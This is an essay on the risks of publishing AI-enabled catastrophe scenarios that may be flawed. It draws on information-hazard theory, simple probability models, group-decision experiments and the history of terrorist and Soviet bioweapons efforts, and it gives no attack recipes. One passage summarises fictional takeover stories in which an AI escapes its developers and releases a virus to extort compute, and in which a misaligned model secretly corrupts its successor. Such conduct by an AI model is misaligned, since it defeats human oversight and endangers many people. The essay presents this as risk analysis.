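# Publishing AI-enabled catastrophe scenarios when others may know why they would fail

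## What is the problem with publishing a catastrophe scenario that may not work?

An AI-enabled catastrophe scenario describes how people could cause mass harm with an AI system's help. A researcher may write one to convince sceptics that the danger is real, and an official may write one to help decide which defences to fund. But the same text could also explain the danger to anyone who wants to cause it, so each author has to decide how much to publish, and to whom.

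Deciding whether to publish a scenario would be hard even if authors knew it was sound, and often they don't. A plan is viable for a given attacker if it would work when that attacker tried it as described, so a plan can be beyond a lone amateur but well within reach of a state. Some plans that look viable contain a fatal flaw, such as a step that nobody can carry out or a safeguard the author has never heard of. The author then wrongly believes the plan is viable, and the person who could correct the mistake may work in another field and not know the plan exists.

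A commenter on an AI safety forum complained that most writing about AI risk skips over how exactly a disaster would happen, because the details are hard to predict and supposedly don't matter, and that this omission makes the writing less persuasive. The commenter had a few very specific world-ending scenarios that they thought were quite plausible, but had kept them private for fear of making them more likely. They asked at what point the benefit of convincing people would outweigh that risk.

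The respondent was encouraging, arguing that whoever controls the first superintelligent systems (AI that far exceeds human ability) will already know most of the realistic scenarios, because governments and technology companies spend heavily on working them out. The respondent added that the commenter was almost certainly not the first to think of theirs, that about 99.9999999% of the potential audience could never carry out such scenarios, and that public discussion might eventually lead to preventive laws. The percentage is rhetorical, but taken literally it leaves about eight people on Earth, and the worry is about people like them. The estimate also fits scenarios that require control of a superintelligence. Nobody knows how many people could carry out a plan that requires only a commercial chatbot and some determination.

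Another poster asked how far to censor themselves, given that AI systems can read forum posts too. They had tried to argue themselves out of the worry by noting that chess players lose games by defending against imaginary threats and that dictators stay in power by making people afraid to talk to one another, but they still felt uneasy. A respondent told them that such ideas are rarely as dangerous as the people who come up with them suppose, that others have probably had them already, and that anything with an important upside and no obvious large downside is worth sharing. The respondent added that anxious people overweight the downside and enthusiasts overweight the upside. That is probably right, but it doesn't help either group tell how far off they are.

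Most respondents assumed that the scenario works and said that releasing it would change little. Only the last respondent raised the possibility that it doesn't work, remarking that powerful-seeming ideas fail for all sorts of reasons. If the first commenter's scenarios have such flaws, keeping them secret has protected nobody and has left the commenter more frightened than the facts warrant. Publishing them might have brought a correction, but it might also have persuaded a few thousand readers of something false or given an attacker a draft to fix.

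### True information and false plans

The vocabulary for arguments of this kind comes from *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, the idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb may be all that a well-prepared developer needs to work out the rest. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to ideas or data that are already available.

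For scenario writers, attention hazard is probably the one to worry about most. Bostrom argues that there are countless ways of doing harm, and an adversary has to search through a great many to find an effective one. Experts who publish their fears about a small group of methods do part of that search for him. The more accurately defenders concentrate on their worst weaknesses, the more useful their published deliberations become to the other side. Suppressing an idea doesn't reliably help either, since an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom illustrates the allure of banned texts with *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

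All of this covers only true information. Bostrom explicitly sets false information aside, remarking that many of the ways it does harm are obvious. For example, someone who wrongly believes that a carcinogenic drug is safe may take it. A plan with a fatal flaw therefore seems to fall outside his definition, because it is mistaken about how to cause harm.

Publishing a catastrophe scenario can be harmful even if the scenario wouldn't work. Most of its steps may be correct, and a reader can learn from those even if one wrong step would make the plan fail. Publication also reveals that a competent person considered this route and was frightened by it, which can draw attention to the route even if the fear is unjustified. The writer of one al-Qaeda memo said the group's enemies had drawn its attention to biological weapons by publicly worrying about them.

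True information can mislead as well as attract. Bostrom calls this an "ideological hazard", and although the name fits catastrophe scenarios badly, his example applies to them. Bob believes that a certain scripture is literally true and that he must do whatever it commands. He doesn't know that it contains an instruction to drink sea water. If someone tells him, he learns a true fact about the text and harms himself because of the false belief he already held. Similarly, a reader who assumes that experts fear only what would work, and who learns that they fear a certain plan, will wrongly conclude that the plan would work. Both alarmed voters and aspiring attackers can make this inference.

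Bostrom suggests that when partial information is dangerous, the best response may be to provide more information. That advice is easy to follow in Bob's case. When a plan is flawed, however, the missing information is the flaw, and stating it clearly may give an attacker what they most need. Publishing the correction is safe and settles the matter if the plan depends on something physically impossible, but if the plan only lacks a part, attackers can learn from the correction which part is missing.

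### Families, pathways and recipes

How much a scenario reveals depends on its level of detail. The most general level is a family of scenarios, such as those in which someone uses AI to attack computer networks. A specific pathway sets out who does what, in which order, and why the existing defences don't stop it. A recipe adds the quantities, tools and instructions that a person could follow. Hardly anyone defends publishing recipes or objects to discussing families, so the dispute is mainly about pathways.

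A good deal of policy argument needs only families of scenarios. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a personal opinion essay published in July, the computer scientist Barak (2026) sorts the ways the arrival of highly capable AI could go badly into five groups: catastrophic misuse, loss of control over misaligned systems, concentration of power in a few hands, a geopolitical shift towards authoritarian states, and a "hot mess" in which many smaller problems combine. Under misuse, he discusses cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons without describing a plan for any of them.

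He still expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, because cheap coding makes bugs cheap to fix and even a small business could afford automated security staff working around the clock. For the other weapons, he points to physical obstacles, since an attacker must obtain materials, manufacture something and distribute it, all without detection. He thinks biological weapons may be the most "information-bottlenecked" of the group, and he recommends early detection of outbreaks, rapid vaccines, better protective equipment and screening of DNA orders. Readers could act on all of these recommendations without seeing any of the pathways.

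Still, Barak admits that he is less sure about the balance between attack and defence for biological weapons than for software. Getting a clearer picture would probably require examining particular routes, because the obstacles he lists arise at particular steps, and an AI system might reduce some of them but not others.

Specific stories also let a reader find the weak link. Barak discusses two. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI called Sable that escapes its developers and creates a virus so that humans desperate for a cure will give it computing power and physical resources. *AI 2027* describes a chain of models, each helping to build the next, until a badly misaligned one secretly ensures that its successor is worse. Barak finds the second story much more realistic because it relies less on a sudden jump in capability. This is an objection to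 one step of the Sable story, and nobody could have raised it against a heading like "loss of control".

Those two stories are detailed, but they carry little risk of human imitation because an AI carries out the plan. Their details also don't have to be right. People who defend the general worry about superintelligence often compare humanity to an amateur playing chess against the champion Magnus Carlsen. One can be sure that the amateur will lose without being able to name the winning move. The comparison doesn't extend to misuse, because a human attacker with a chatbot doesn't have that kind of advantage over the rest of humanity. Someone who claims that this attacker could kill millions needs to explain how. The demand for a specific pathway is therefore strongest in the cases where a reader might be able to carry it out.

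### Four cases

Suppose an author has such a pathway. The plan works or it doesn't, and the author publishes it or keeps it back.

| | The author publishes | The author withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **The plan works** | Defenders gain a warning. Attackers gain a route, and potential victims lose if the attackers move first. | Potential victims gain time, until an attacker finds the route independently. Defenders lose the warning. |
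| **The plan fails** | The author and the public gain if someone supplies the correction, and lose if nobody does. Attackers may waste effort, or gain a draft to repair. | Attackers gain nothing. The author keeps a false fear, and those who rely on the author's judgement share it. |

If a working plan is published, the outcome depends on whether defenders can respond before attackers use it. Software defenders can sometimes close a hole within days, while a country that needs new vaccines or better outbreak surveillance may need years, so publishing can be sensible in the first case and reckless in the second. Withholding a working plan only delays the threat. Barak similarly regards AI models' refusals to answer questions about dangerous weapons as a way to "buy time", and wants people to use that time to build stronger defences. An author who tells nobody also delays the threat, but defenders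 can't use the delay to prepare for something they don't know about.

A published plan can fall far short of catastrophe and still kill people, and a failed attempt may teach the attacker where the flaw was. A flawed plan may have some value as a decoy, because an attacker who pursues it isn't pursuing something better, but these risks weigh against publishing it.

The remaining case is a flawed plan that stays private. It can still distort the author's judgement, though this harm is the easiest to overlook. The author may rely on a plan that nobody else has examined when advising a government, answering a survey about the likelihood of disaster or choosing a career. Authors also seldom stay completely silent. The forum commenter withheld the scenarios but announced that they existed, which gave readers a reason for alarm and no way to check it.

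The author has to choose whether to publish without knowing whether the plan would work. Doubting the plan doesn't settle the choice, because an author who becomes less confident that it works should expect less harm from attackers who copy it as written, but also less value from the warning. Having somebody check the plan becomes more valuable as that confidence falls.

### Three analysts

Suppose a biologist, a software engineer and a shipping expert each have one plan. The biologist's plan would fail because of a transport problem that the shipping expert would spot at once. The shipping expert's plan relies on software that the engineer knows doesn't work as the plan requires. The engineer's plan rests on an error about biology. Each of them could correct another's plan, but none of them knows this because they have never discussed their plans.

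Three experts from separate fields could each say that someone could cause a catastrophe with AI's help, because each has a plan they have checked as well as they can. An observer would count three experts in agreement, even if none of the plans would work.

Pooling means bringing together what different people know about a plan. If the analysts pool in private, they may find within an afternoon that all three plans would fail, but nobody outside the group learns anything from them. If they pool in public, the people who see why the plans fail may include someone able to fix one. If they publish the plans but nobody corrects them, perhaps because the shipping expert doesn't read biology journals, the public is left with three frightening plans and no particular reason to doubt them.

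The example favours pooling because someone in the room knows about each flaw. Suppose instead that the engineer's plan has no flaw. After the closed-room discussion, three people know a viable plan that only one knew before, and they have ruled out the two unworkable plans among which it was hidden. The example doesn't show how often real plans resemble the first version.

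## Could every known plan be flawed while most experts believe one would work?

Yes. What happened to the three analysts could happen to three hundred. A survey that asked them only whether such an attack is possible would find a consensus even if no plan had more than one supporter.

It's harder to say how likely this is. A small model with illustrative numbers helps by showing what someone must assume to believe that pooled knowledge would reveal a flaw in every plan.

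### Ten plans at 30% each

Suppose ten authors each have one plan and give it a 30% chance of working, so each thinks their own plan will probably fail. If the plans are independent, meaning that whether one works doesn't change the chance that another does, the chance that all ten fail is 0.7^10, or about 3%. The chance that at least one works is therefore about 97%.

Ten people who each doubt their own plan should become nearly certain, on hearing about the other nine, that at least one of the plans would work. All ten plans could still be flawed, and a meeting could show that they are. But by the ten people's own estimates, the chance that every plan fails is only 3%. Anyone who thinks it is much likelier has to reject either those estimates or the assumption that the plans' chances of working are independent.

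The assumption that the plans succeed or fail independently is easier to challenge. People who read the same papers tend to rely on the same steps. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a single obstacle defeats all ten plans, and that each plan otherwise has an independent 60% chance of working. Each author would still give their own plan a 30% chance, but the chance that at least one plan works would drop from 97% to about 50%. If either all ten plans work or none do, it drops to 30%.

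Plans for physical weapons plausibly share obstacles, since the hurdles Barak lists stand in the way of nearly every plan. This is only partly comforting, because a new tool that removes an obstacle to ten plans removes it for all ten at once.

### When nobody objects

Now take a single plan and show it to k experts. Each has a chance d of spotting a fatal flaw if there is one, independently of the others, and for the moment nobody raises a mistaken objection. A single objection is then enough to sink the plan. If nobody objects, belief in the plan rises from p to

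p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)^k)

The top line is the chance that the plan works. The bottom line adds the chance that it has a flaw that all k experts miss. With p = 0.3 and d = 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Experts consulted | Chance that nobody objects | Belief in the plan if nobody objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 35% |
| 3 | 66% | 46% |
| 5 | 53% | 57% |
| 10 | 38% | 80% |
| 20 | 31% | 97% |

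Pooling experts' knowledge can support a plan as well as refute it. If ten experts point out no flaw in a plan that its author thought would probably fail, their silence is enough evidence to conclude that it would probably work.

How strongly the experts' silence supports a plan depends on how hard they looked and whether they could have recognised the flaw. If each had only a 2% chance of noticing it, perhaps because it lay outside their field or because they skimmed the document, ten silences raise belief that the plan would work from 30% to only 34%. If the ten trained together and overlook the same things, their silence may count as that of only two independent reviewers, which raises belief to 40%. An author who sends a plan to ten colleagues and hears nothing back usually can't tell which of these situations applies, and may well end up 80% sure.

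### What an author can expect beforehand

With ten experts, there is a 62.5% chance that at least one spots a flaw and the author's belief falls to zero, and a 37.5% chance that none does and it rises to 80%. The average of the two results, weighted by their chances, is 0.625 × 0 + 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.3, which equals the author's starting belief.

This holds whatever the numbers, because under probability theory a person's current belief must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely they think each result is. Good news is more likely here, but bad news would change the author's estimate more. So an author can't expect pooling to reassure them on average. An author who is sure that some expert would find a real fatal flaw already believes the plan has one, so 30% isn't their actual estimate. Someone who is 95% confident that a correct refutation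 exists can give the plan at most a 5% chance of working.

An observer who gives the plan a 3% chance of working will expect the meeting to lower the author's estimate of 30%. The claim that every plan would prove flawed under scrutiny is best read as a claim that authors are badly overconfident. That claim needs evidence about authors and their plans, and the possibility of experts meeting to compare notes doesn't provide any.

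Every known plan could plausibly be flawed without most experts realizing it, because a plan with many steps works only if all of them succeed, and authors easily miss some. An author who counts eight steps and gives each an 86% chance of success will estimate a 30% chance for the whole plan. If it really takes sixteen steps of the same difficulty, the chance is 9%. The missing steps often require tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down, so an author who works from published papers won't see them. The problem is worse for authors writing outside their own field, who may know the principle behind a step but not why practitioners find it hard.

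Selection makes matters worse. People write down the plans that strike them as most convincing, and these will include many that they have overrated. (The effect is a relative of the unilateralist's curse, in which the person who most misjudges an action is the one most likely to take it.)

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also make the estimate too low. An attacker can retry a failed step, switch methods or recruit someone who knows how to do it. A step with a 50% chance of success on each attempt has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. The author may also have allowed for unseen difficulties before choosing 30%. The case for a lower p is strong when an outsider has worked alone from the literature, but much weaker when a team of practitioners is describing its own work.

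The cut would have to be very large. Reducing each plan's chance tenfold, to 3%, still leaves a 26% chance that at least one of ten independent plans works. To be 95% confident that all ten would fail, a person must give each one about a 0.5% chance of working. That is a bold claim about plans that competent people have checked as well as they could. Measurements of how often AI-assisted plans would work are a better basis for it than general arguments about human error.

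### Do groups pool what they know?

The model assumes that an expert who sees a flaw mentions it and that the others take notice. Psychologists have tested assumptions like these since the 1980s with hidden-profile experiments. In these experiments, the facts that the whole group knows favour a worse option, but the facts that individual members alone know favour the best one when combined.

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports the original experiment, in which 228 university students, in groups of four, chose a student body president from three hypothetical candidates. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad and four neutral, while each rival had four good, four bad and eight neutral. In some groups, every member read all of these points. In the others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, though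 the four members together had all eight. The experimenters warned everyone that their descriptions might be incomplete and that other members might know things they didn't.

Candidate A was the choice of 83% of the 18 groups whose members had all the information, but only 18% of the 38 groups in which the experimenters had divided it among members. Talking didn't help, and in the version that steered everyone towards Candidate B, support for B rose from 61% of members before the discussion to 75% afterwards. The seven groups that chose A despite having divided information all happened to start with at least two members who preferred A.

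Stasser and Titus explain this partly by arithmetic. If each of four members has, say, a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four has an 87% chance of coming up, while a fact known to only one has a 40% chance. Members also tend to recall and argue from facts that support the option they already prefer.

Later work has mostly supported this. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024), it found that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups with full information. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) gives two more results from the meta-analysis. The share of the unique information that a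 group mentioned correlated fairly strongly with the quality of its decision (r = 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect relationship). The share of discussion spent on unique information correlated more weakly (r = 0.25). Groups seem to do better by mentioning every fact once than by discussing a few of them at length.

Financial incentives don't eliminate the problem. In an experiment reported in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, group members shared the same goal and could earn money by choosing well, but groups still chose the inferior option most of the time.

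Sharing all the facts is not enough either. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt had individuals read a record of a discussion in which everyone had disclosed everything. The readers had no group to conform to, yet they hardly ever found the best answer, because they judged new facts in light of the preference they had already formed. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation by Faulmüller and others that almost half of all groups would fail for this reason alone.

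A meeting to review a catastrophe scenario can easily have the same structure. Everyone has read a document arguing that the plan works, but only one person knows each reason it wouldn't. If the group behaves like most groups in the experiments, it will discuss the document, and the shipping expert will either not mention the transport problem or mention it once before the conversation moves on. The group will then agree that the plan is frightening. In the model's terms, d would be much lower than anyone supposed.

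Real reviewers might do better. A fatal flaw is more striking than one of a candidate's good points, and experts who are looking for flaws have less reason to defend the plan. *How to improve group decision making* (Jarrett, 2009) describes another meta-analysis, covering 72 studies and 4,795 groups, in which groups performed better on problems with a correct answer than on matters of opinion. Whether a plan would work has a correct answer, although nobody can safely test it. Some hidden-profile groups also succeed. In Sharika and colleagues' own experiment, 23 of 44 groups picked the right candidate for a university post.

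Some flaws, however, can be found only by combining facts that different people know. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) describes an evacuation exercise in which one route crosses a bridge. One member of the group knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Only the two facts together rule out the bridge. Ten excellent experts reviewing a scenario separately could all miss a flaw of this kind. On three exercises of this type, people chose correctly 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% when they had all the facts from the start.

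AI systems also had this difficulty. Li and colleagues tested 15 language models on 65 such tasks. Groups of AI agents that held different facts got 30.1% right, while a single agent with all the facts got 80.7%. Larger groups did worse. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but neither a model's size nor how well it reasoned on its own reliably predicted how well it pooled facts in a group.

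Managing the conversation does help. Nicholson and colleagues report an experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which 40% of groups solved the problem when members exchanged facts before stating their preferences, compared with 7% when preferences came first. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) built a controller for discussions among AI agents. At each turn, it decides whether to challenge the leading answer, ask for clarification, request new evidence or call on an agent that has said little. Groups with the controller were more accurate than groups without it, and sometimes did better than agents that had all the evidence from the start.

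The human result suggests an easy precaution for an author seeking a review, which is to ask each expert what they know about the steps in their own field before telling them the whole plan looks viable.

### Mistaken refutations

The example so far assumes that every objection is correct. Suppose instead that each of the ten experts has a 5% chance of raising a mistaken objection to any plan, including one that works. A working plan then has a 40% chance of receiving at least one mistaken objection, and the organisers will dismiss it if they treat every objection as fatal. A plan that has received at least one unchecked objection still has about a 16% chance of working, so someone has to check the objections as carefully as the plans.

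Careful checking doesn't remove the doubt either. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a reassuring argument gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does. The overall chance of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

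One in a thousand is a reasonable estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Serious errors are more common than retractions, since many flawed papers stay in print. Yet experts sometimes quote far smaller risks. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind such a figure is far greater than the figure itself.

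In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers were specialists working in their own field, and they knew what was at stake.

The other case is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State. Part of the argument for its safety was that natural collisions between particles in space hadn't destroyed the planets and stars. The collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in this argument. Nobody would be around to observe a world where such collisions had destroyed the Earth, so the Earth's survival proves less than it seems to. They corrected for the gap and still found the risk to be minute, so the conclusion had been right even though the argument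 for it was flawed.

The same reasoning applies to refuted plans, although the probabilities are larger. Suppose that one refutation in thirty is mistaken, and that a plan whose refutation is mistaken has its original 30% chance of working. Each refuted plan then has a 1% chance of working. If a meeting refutes all ten, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one plan works is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. This is far lower than 97%, but still too high for anyone to dismiss the danger of mass death.

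Better refutations reduce this chance. If only one in a thousand is mistaken, the chance for the ten plans together falls to about 0.3%, though an afternoon's discussion is unlikely to be that reliable. Finding a second, independent flaw in each plan would reduce the chance by about as much, because both refutations would have to be wrong for the plan to work. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for combining arguments in this way. It argued that any black holes would decay, and that if they didn't, they probably couldn't shed their electric charge in the way a dangerous one would have to. It also argued that, even if both of those arguments failed, the survival of dense stars showed that such black holes would grow too slowly to matter.

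### Repairs and unlisted plans

A correct refutation covers only the plan as described, and a small change may avoid the flaw. If each of ten flawed plans has a 10% chance of a repair within an attacker's reach, there is a 65% chance that at least one can be made to work. Refutations also go out of date. For example, the objection that a step takes years of practice no longer holds once an attacker can have a machine or a hired specialist do it.

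There are also plans that nobody presented at the meeting. Even on the generous assumption that the ten refuted plans were a random sample of all the plans people might devise, their failure doesn't confidently rule out a success rate as high as a quarter. At that rate, a sample of ten would still contain no working plan about 6% of the time. A hundred failures in a row would lower the plausible upper limit on the share of plans that work to about 3%, which could still mean many working plans if people can devise thousands.

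The sample wouldn't be random, either. Attackers don't submit their plans for review, and governments classify theirs. Authors who seriously fear that their plan would work have the strongest reason to keep it private, as the forum commenter did. Reviewers therefore tend to see the plans that worried their authors least, and refuting those is weak evidence that the rest would fail.

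## What do would-be attackers do with a flawed plan?

The evidence is thin because attackers seldom write down why they chose a weapon, and people who read about a plan and then drop it leave no record. It comes from a stolen computer, interviews with defectors, several criminal cases and two American deception operations. Still, it shows that an alarming idea can attract attackers even when it is partly wrong. Such an idea can also waste their time, but some attackers who fail go on to try something deadlier.

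### Al-Qaeda's yogurt

On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee, about a book on biological and chemical weapons. He said that al-Qaeda had noticed such weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" with its repeated warnings about how simple they were to make from materials that anyone could get. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote the message in a 2009 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

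This is an attacker's own description of an attention hazard. The warnings also led Zawahiri to believe that the weapons were easy to make, which his group soon found was false.

He and Atef started a programme the following month, code-named "Yogurt", with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Their first specialist, a Pakistani microbiologist named Abdur Rauf Ahmed, went to Europe to look for materials, failed to get what he needed and wrote back asking for more money. Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His replacement, Yazid Sufaat, had a bachelor's degree and had been a captain in the Malaysian army's medical corps. Sufaat worked in a laboratory in Kandahar until the American-led invasion of October 2001, then tried to restart the work in Indonesia, where the man he approached at a research institute refused to help. Malaysian police arrested Sufaat that December.

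In this version, the programme was poor, badly staffed and unsuccessful. Harmouch (2025) gives a more alarming account in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*. She writes that Rauf and Sufaat did obtain anthrax strains, that Sufaat told al-Qaeda's leaders that his work was successful, and that only the invasion stopped them. Pita and Gunaratna concede that Sufaat could have found a dangerous strain locally, and note that an American commission concluded in 2005 that the programme was more advanced than intelligence agencies had first estimated.

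Sufaat had an obvious reason to exaggerate to the men who employed him, and having a strain is far from having a weapon. Even so, if Harmouch is right, Western warnings may have started an effort that would have worked with a few more years of peace in Afghanistan. If Pita and Gunaratna are right, the warnings only led al-Qaeda to waste a few thousand dollars.

### How much does one message prove?

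The message is better evidence than most because Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague. He wasn't trying to frighten the public or justify himself to it, and he had no clear motive to credit his enemies with the idea.

Zawahiri's remark comes from only one message. According to ArtsJournal (2004), the computer held nearly a thousand text documents, and the journalist Alan Cullison bought it in Kabul after thieves had taken it from al-Qaeda's office. The remark is so quotable that it was likely to become famous whether or not it was typical of what the group's leaders thought.

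The group's interest also has other explanations. George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, dated al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas. Bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty in 1998, a year before Zawahiri's message. Pita and Gunaratna add that the structure al-Qaeda adopted in the early 1990s already included a committee for them. Zawahiri may have meant only biological and chemical weapons, so none of this contradicts him, but it makes it hard to believe that Western warnings created the ambition.

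Nobody knows which warnings he had in mind. Pita and Gunaratna suggest a television appearance in November 1997 by William Cohen, the American defence secretary, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. A photograph of the appearance was allegedly found in Afghanistan. If Cohen was the source, al-Qaeda was attracted by a general type of scenario and a prop, without any explanation of how to carry out an attack.

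The warnings most plausibly influenced which weapon al-Qaeda tried and when, but probably not whether it wanted such a weapon. That is a smaller effect than people usually claim for the message, but it isn't trivial, because a published fear can help an organisation that already wants to kill on a large scale but hasn't settled on a method.

### Bans and books

A similar story circulates about Japan. According to Pacific Atrocities Education's *Imperial Japan's Chemical Warfare Development Program*, the 1925 Geneva Protocol, the treaty against using chemical and biological weapons, encouraged Ishii Shiro, who later led the army's Unit 731. He supposedly reasoned that if the whole world was willing to outlaw such a weapon, it could help Japan expand.

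*A Short History of Biological Warfare* (Carus, 2017) describes the Japanese attacks in China as the most extensive use of biological weapons on record, and says that almost all the known victims of biological warfare were Chinese, mostly civilians. But the evidence about Ishii's motive is weak. The source, Pacific Atrocities Education, is an educational group writing long after the events, and Ishii was also promoting biological weapons to his superiors as cheaper than conventional ones. A treaty that showed how seriously other countries took the subject would have helped him make his case, even if it had played no part in his own thinking.

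If he did reason this way, he made the same mistake as a reader who takes experts' fear of a plan as proof that it would work. Governments can ban a weapon because it is cruel, or because they fear what it may become.

Soon after the Second World War, Theodor Rosebury, an American scientist who had led wartime research on airborne infection, published an article and a book on biological warfare. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that these writings unexpectedly convinced Soviet leaders that biological weapons were useful. Some of the former weapons scientists he and Milton Leitenberg interviewed said the writings were the main reason the Soviet government expanded its programme in the 1950s.

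Several informants are stronger evidence than one message, though they were speaking decades later about decisions that others had made. Elsewhere, Zilinskas gives more weight to practical information that the Red Army captured from the Japanese programme. The Soviet government had also been working on biological weapons since the 1920s, so Rosebury seems to have helped persuade people who already had laboratories.

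### Could a flawed plan work as a decoy?

If al-Qaeda's anthrax programme wasted the group's time, a flawed plan may have some value as a decoy. On this view, attackers' false belief that the plan would work protects the public, and an expert who corrects it helps the attackers.

Evidence from smaller groups supports this. Peter Bergen's history of terrorists' attempts at such weapons, published in CTC Sentinel (2026), lists militants in Britain, Germany and India who tried to make the poison ricin or gathered the material for it between 2003 and 2025. None of them deployed a ricin weapon. Pita and Gunaratna found that online jihadist manuals gave useless procedures for making toxins, so some readers presumably followed instructions that could not have worked. Insurgents in Iraq added chlorine to their bombs in 2006 and 2007, and a CIA officer who worked against them told Bergen that the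 victims were dying from the blast, not the chlorine.

Simple methods are often deadlier than sophisticated ones. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people, and the FBI held Bruce Ivins, one of the leading biological weapons researchers in the United States, solely responsible. In 2016 Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, killed 49 people with guns in an Orlando nightclub. If someone like Mateen spends a year on a bad recipe for ricin instead, the public may well be safer.

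But the saving depends on what the attacker gives up, and the danger depends on what happens if someone repairs the plan. Let q be the share of people taking up the flawed plan who would otherwise have carried out an attack, h the average number of people each of those attacks would have killed, H the number the repaired plan would kill, and r the chance of a repair for each person who takes it up. If people who take up the plan abandon their other attacks, the decoy saves lives on average only when

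r < q × h / H

Suppose that everyone who takes up the flawed plan would otherwise have attacked and killed ten people. If the plan is for a crude poison that would kill a hundred people if it worked, the decoy saves lives on balance as long as each person's chance of fixing the plan is below 10%. For a plan that would kill 100,000, the limit is one in 10,000. If only one in ten of these people would otherwise have attacked anyone, because the plan itself inspired the rest, the limit falls to one in 100,000.

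The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Decoys make sense for minor weapons, but anyone who relies on one for a catastrophe needs to be nearly certain that nobody will fix it. It is hard for an author to be that certain without knowing where the flaw is.

The calculation also overstates the value of decoys because it assumes that an attacker does one thing at a time. Al-Qaeda was running its anthrax programme while it prepared the attacks of 11 September 2001. The programme took only a few thousand dollars and a couple of specialists, so it's hard to see how it could have diverted the group from its main plot.

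### A false belief that lasted three decades

The Soviet Union lost years to a scientific error. Beginning in the 1930s, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko used doctored data to convince Stalin that he could multiply crop yields, and the state later forbade biologists to teach or practise ordinary genetics. His influence over policy lasted until Khrushchev fell in 1964. Zilinskas thinks this is probably one reason the Soviet biological weapons programme achieved so little in the 1960s. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked in the programme, claimed that it had become so unproductive that the military command considered closing it.

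Another probable reason, according to Zilinskas, is that most senior officers had come to think nuclear weapons far superior. Even so, this is a fair example of a false belief that held back people who might have done terrible harm. The belief lasted because a dictatorship suppressed the correction, which did ruinous damage to Soviet biology. Once biologists could study genetics openly again, their leaders caught up with foreign research, and between 1969 and 1971 the government decided to build a much larger weapons programme based on genetic engineering.

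A scenario author in an open society can't count on an error lasting that long, because any specialist who reads the plan may point out the flaw and will usually see no reason to keep quiet.

### When governments planted the error

American officials have deliberately tried to create useful false beliefs. In 1964 the FBI and the US Army began feeding Soviet intelligence disinformation about chemical weapons, including some documents on a biological toxin. Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer working for the Americans, and other agents then helped mislead Moscow about which biological agents the United States had chosen.

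President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. According to a 2013 presentation on the Soviet programme from CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, the deceivers then added the claim that the United States was secretly keeping an offensive programme. They stopped in mid-1971, after the FBI described the operation to a group at the State Department and someone there alerted the National Security Council.

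Garthoff, in *Polyakov's Run* (2000), asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their 2012 history of the Soviet programme, called the operation "a horrendous mistake". According to the Federation of American Scientists in *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, they think it may have reinforced Soviet officials' existing belief that the Americans had never given up their weapons. This belief further spurred the Soviet programme just as it was growing into the largest in the world.

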